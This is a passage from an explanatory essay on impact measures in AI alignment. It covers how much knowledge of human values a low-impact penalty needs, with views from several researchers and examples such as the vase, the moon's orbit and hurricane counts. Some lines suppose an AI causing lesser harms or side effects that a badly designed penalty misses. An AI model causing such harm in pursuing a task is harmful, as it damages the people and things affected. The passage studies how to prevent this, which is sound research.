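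The count also assumes that an impact measure needs exactly the same cells as a ranking of values, which Naiff and Goel give reasons to doubt. An impact measure has to be accurate only for plans that it might allow. It can badly misjudge how bad a catastrophe is, as long as the catastrophe still scores above the limit. Designers can also err on the side of calling things impactful, which makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. And as the moon example shows, loosely defined stand-ins can capture much of what has to be measured.

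Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a large impact, although they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Where people do disagree about impact, designers could take the highest score that anyone gives:

d = max(d_A, d_B)

where d_A and d_B are the impacts of an act according to persons A and B. This works for two people, but a large population could veto almost everything. If each of a million people has an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of considering the normal cooling of a data centre a major event, the chance that at least one of them does is above 99.99%.

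Krakovna's main example is a method that learns preferences from the state of the world when the agent starts. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a vase still standing in a busy room is evidence that they have avoided knocking it over. Krakovna says the method effectively learns an impact measure without human input. It still depends on human values, but it infers them from what people have already done, so nobody has to state them. It probably works less well for things people have never had a chance to arrange or protect. For example, the moon's orbit is not evidence that anyone wants it to stay the same.

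The researcher Vaniver considers impact measures a poor way to divide up the alignment problem. Dividing a problem helps only if one can solve the parts separately, and Vaniver thinks a good impact measure would be part of implementing a solution to alignment, not a step towards finding one. But Vaniver sees a possible use for the research. Designers usually try to teach a system values by asking people which of two situations is better. They could instead ask how different the situations are, or in what way, and so teach the system which distinctions people draw. By the ugly duckling theorem, the situations themselves don't determine the answers, so the system would learn something from each answer about how much weight people give to different features. Vaniver hopes this might make other alignment problems easier, but doubts it addresses the main obstacles to teaching a system values.

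How much information about values a measure needs also depends on what it should prevent. The researcher Wei Dai thinks that negative side effects in general are too complex to capture. Attainable utility preservation seemed to him to aim only at avoiding catastrophes. That should require less information about values, but he pointed out that the AI could still do lesser harm, so people couldn't safely use it for ordinary goals such as inventing a better widget. Yudkowsky suggests that operators could approve a short list of good consequences and the measure would report any other large effect of a plan for them to judge, so the measure wouldn't have to determine which effects are bad.

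One commenter argued that lowering impact is the same task as alignment, because an event's importance keeps changing as its consequences unfold. An agent that leaves a vase intact seems to have no impact, until someone hits their head on it. If that person would have become a second Hitler, the judgement changes again. The example shows that nobody can calculate every consequence, but a penalty that averages over possible outcomes first ignores those that can't be foreseen.

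There is therefore much better evidence that a useful measure needs some information about values than that it needs all of it. Shah accepts the weaker claim in his reply to *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*, but thinks very little follows from it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of knowledge about human values, and Shah thinks it possibly contained more than he has. Another participant in the debate distinguished broad preferences, something like common sense, from the exact preferences that ambitious value learning would require. But an AI can contain the information that hospitals need their records while its penalty is calculated only from air pressures, so designers also have to make the penalty depend on that information.

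### Why the choice isn't arbitrary

The ugly duckling theorem covers only the case where all predicates count equally, and it gives no reason to count them equally when the measure has a purpose. It therefore doesn't show that every choice of variables is as good as any other. Blumson cites writers who have drawn similarly radical conclusions, such as that classifying living things by overall similarity is hopeless.

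Once designers have said what they want to protect, whether a given variable is enough to protect it is a question of fact. A yearly hurricane count would not detect an attack that steered hurricanes toward industrial coasts without changing their number. Similarly, once people have decided what they want to drive across a bridge, a structural engineer can determine whether a given beam will carry those loads.

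Designers still have some freedom in choosing variables. Those who want to protect people from hurricanes could count landfalls by city or by district, and either might work. A more serious difficulty is that people don't all want to protect the same things. Filan, for example, disagrees with Armstrong and Levinstein about the breakfast that tips an election. Both sides might learn from better physics how often a breakfast decides an election, but they could agree on that number and still disagree about whether "who wins" belongs on the list of variables.
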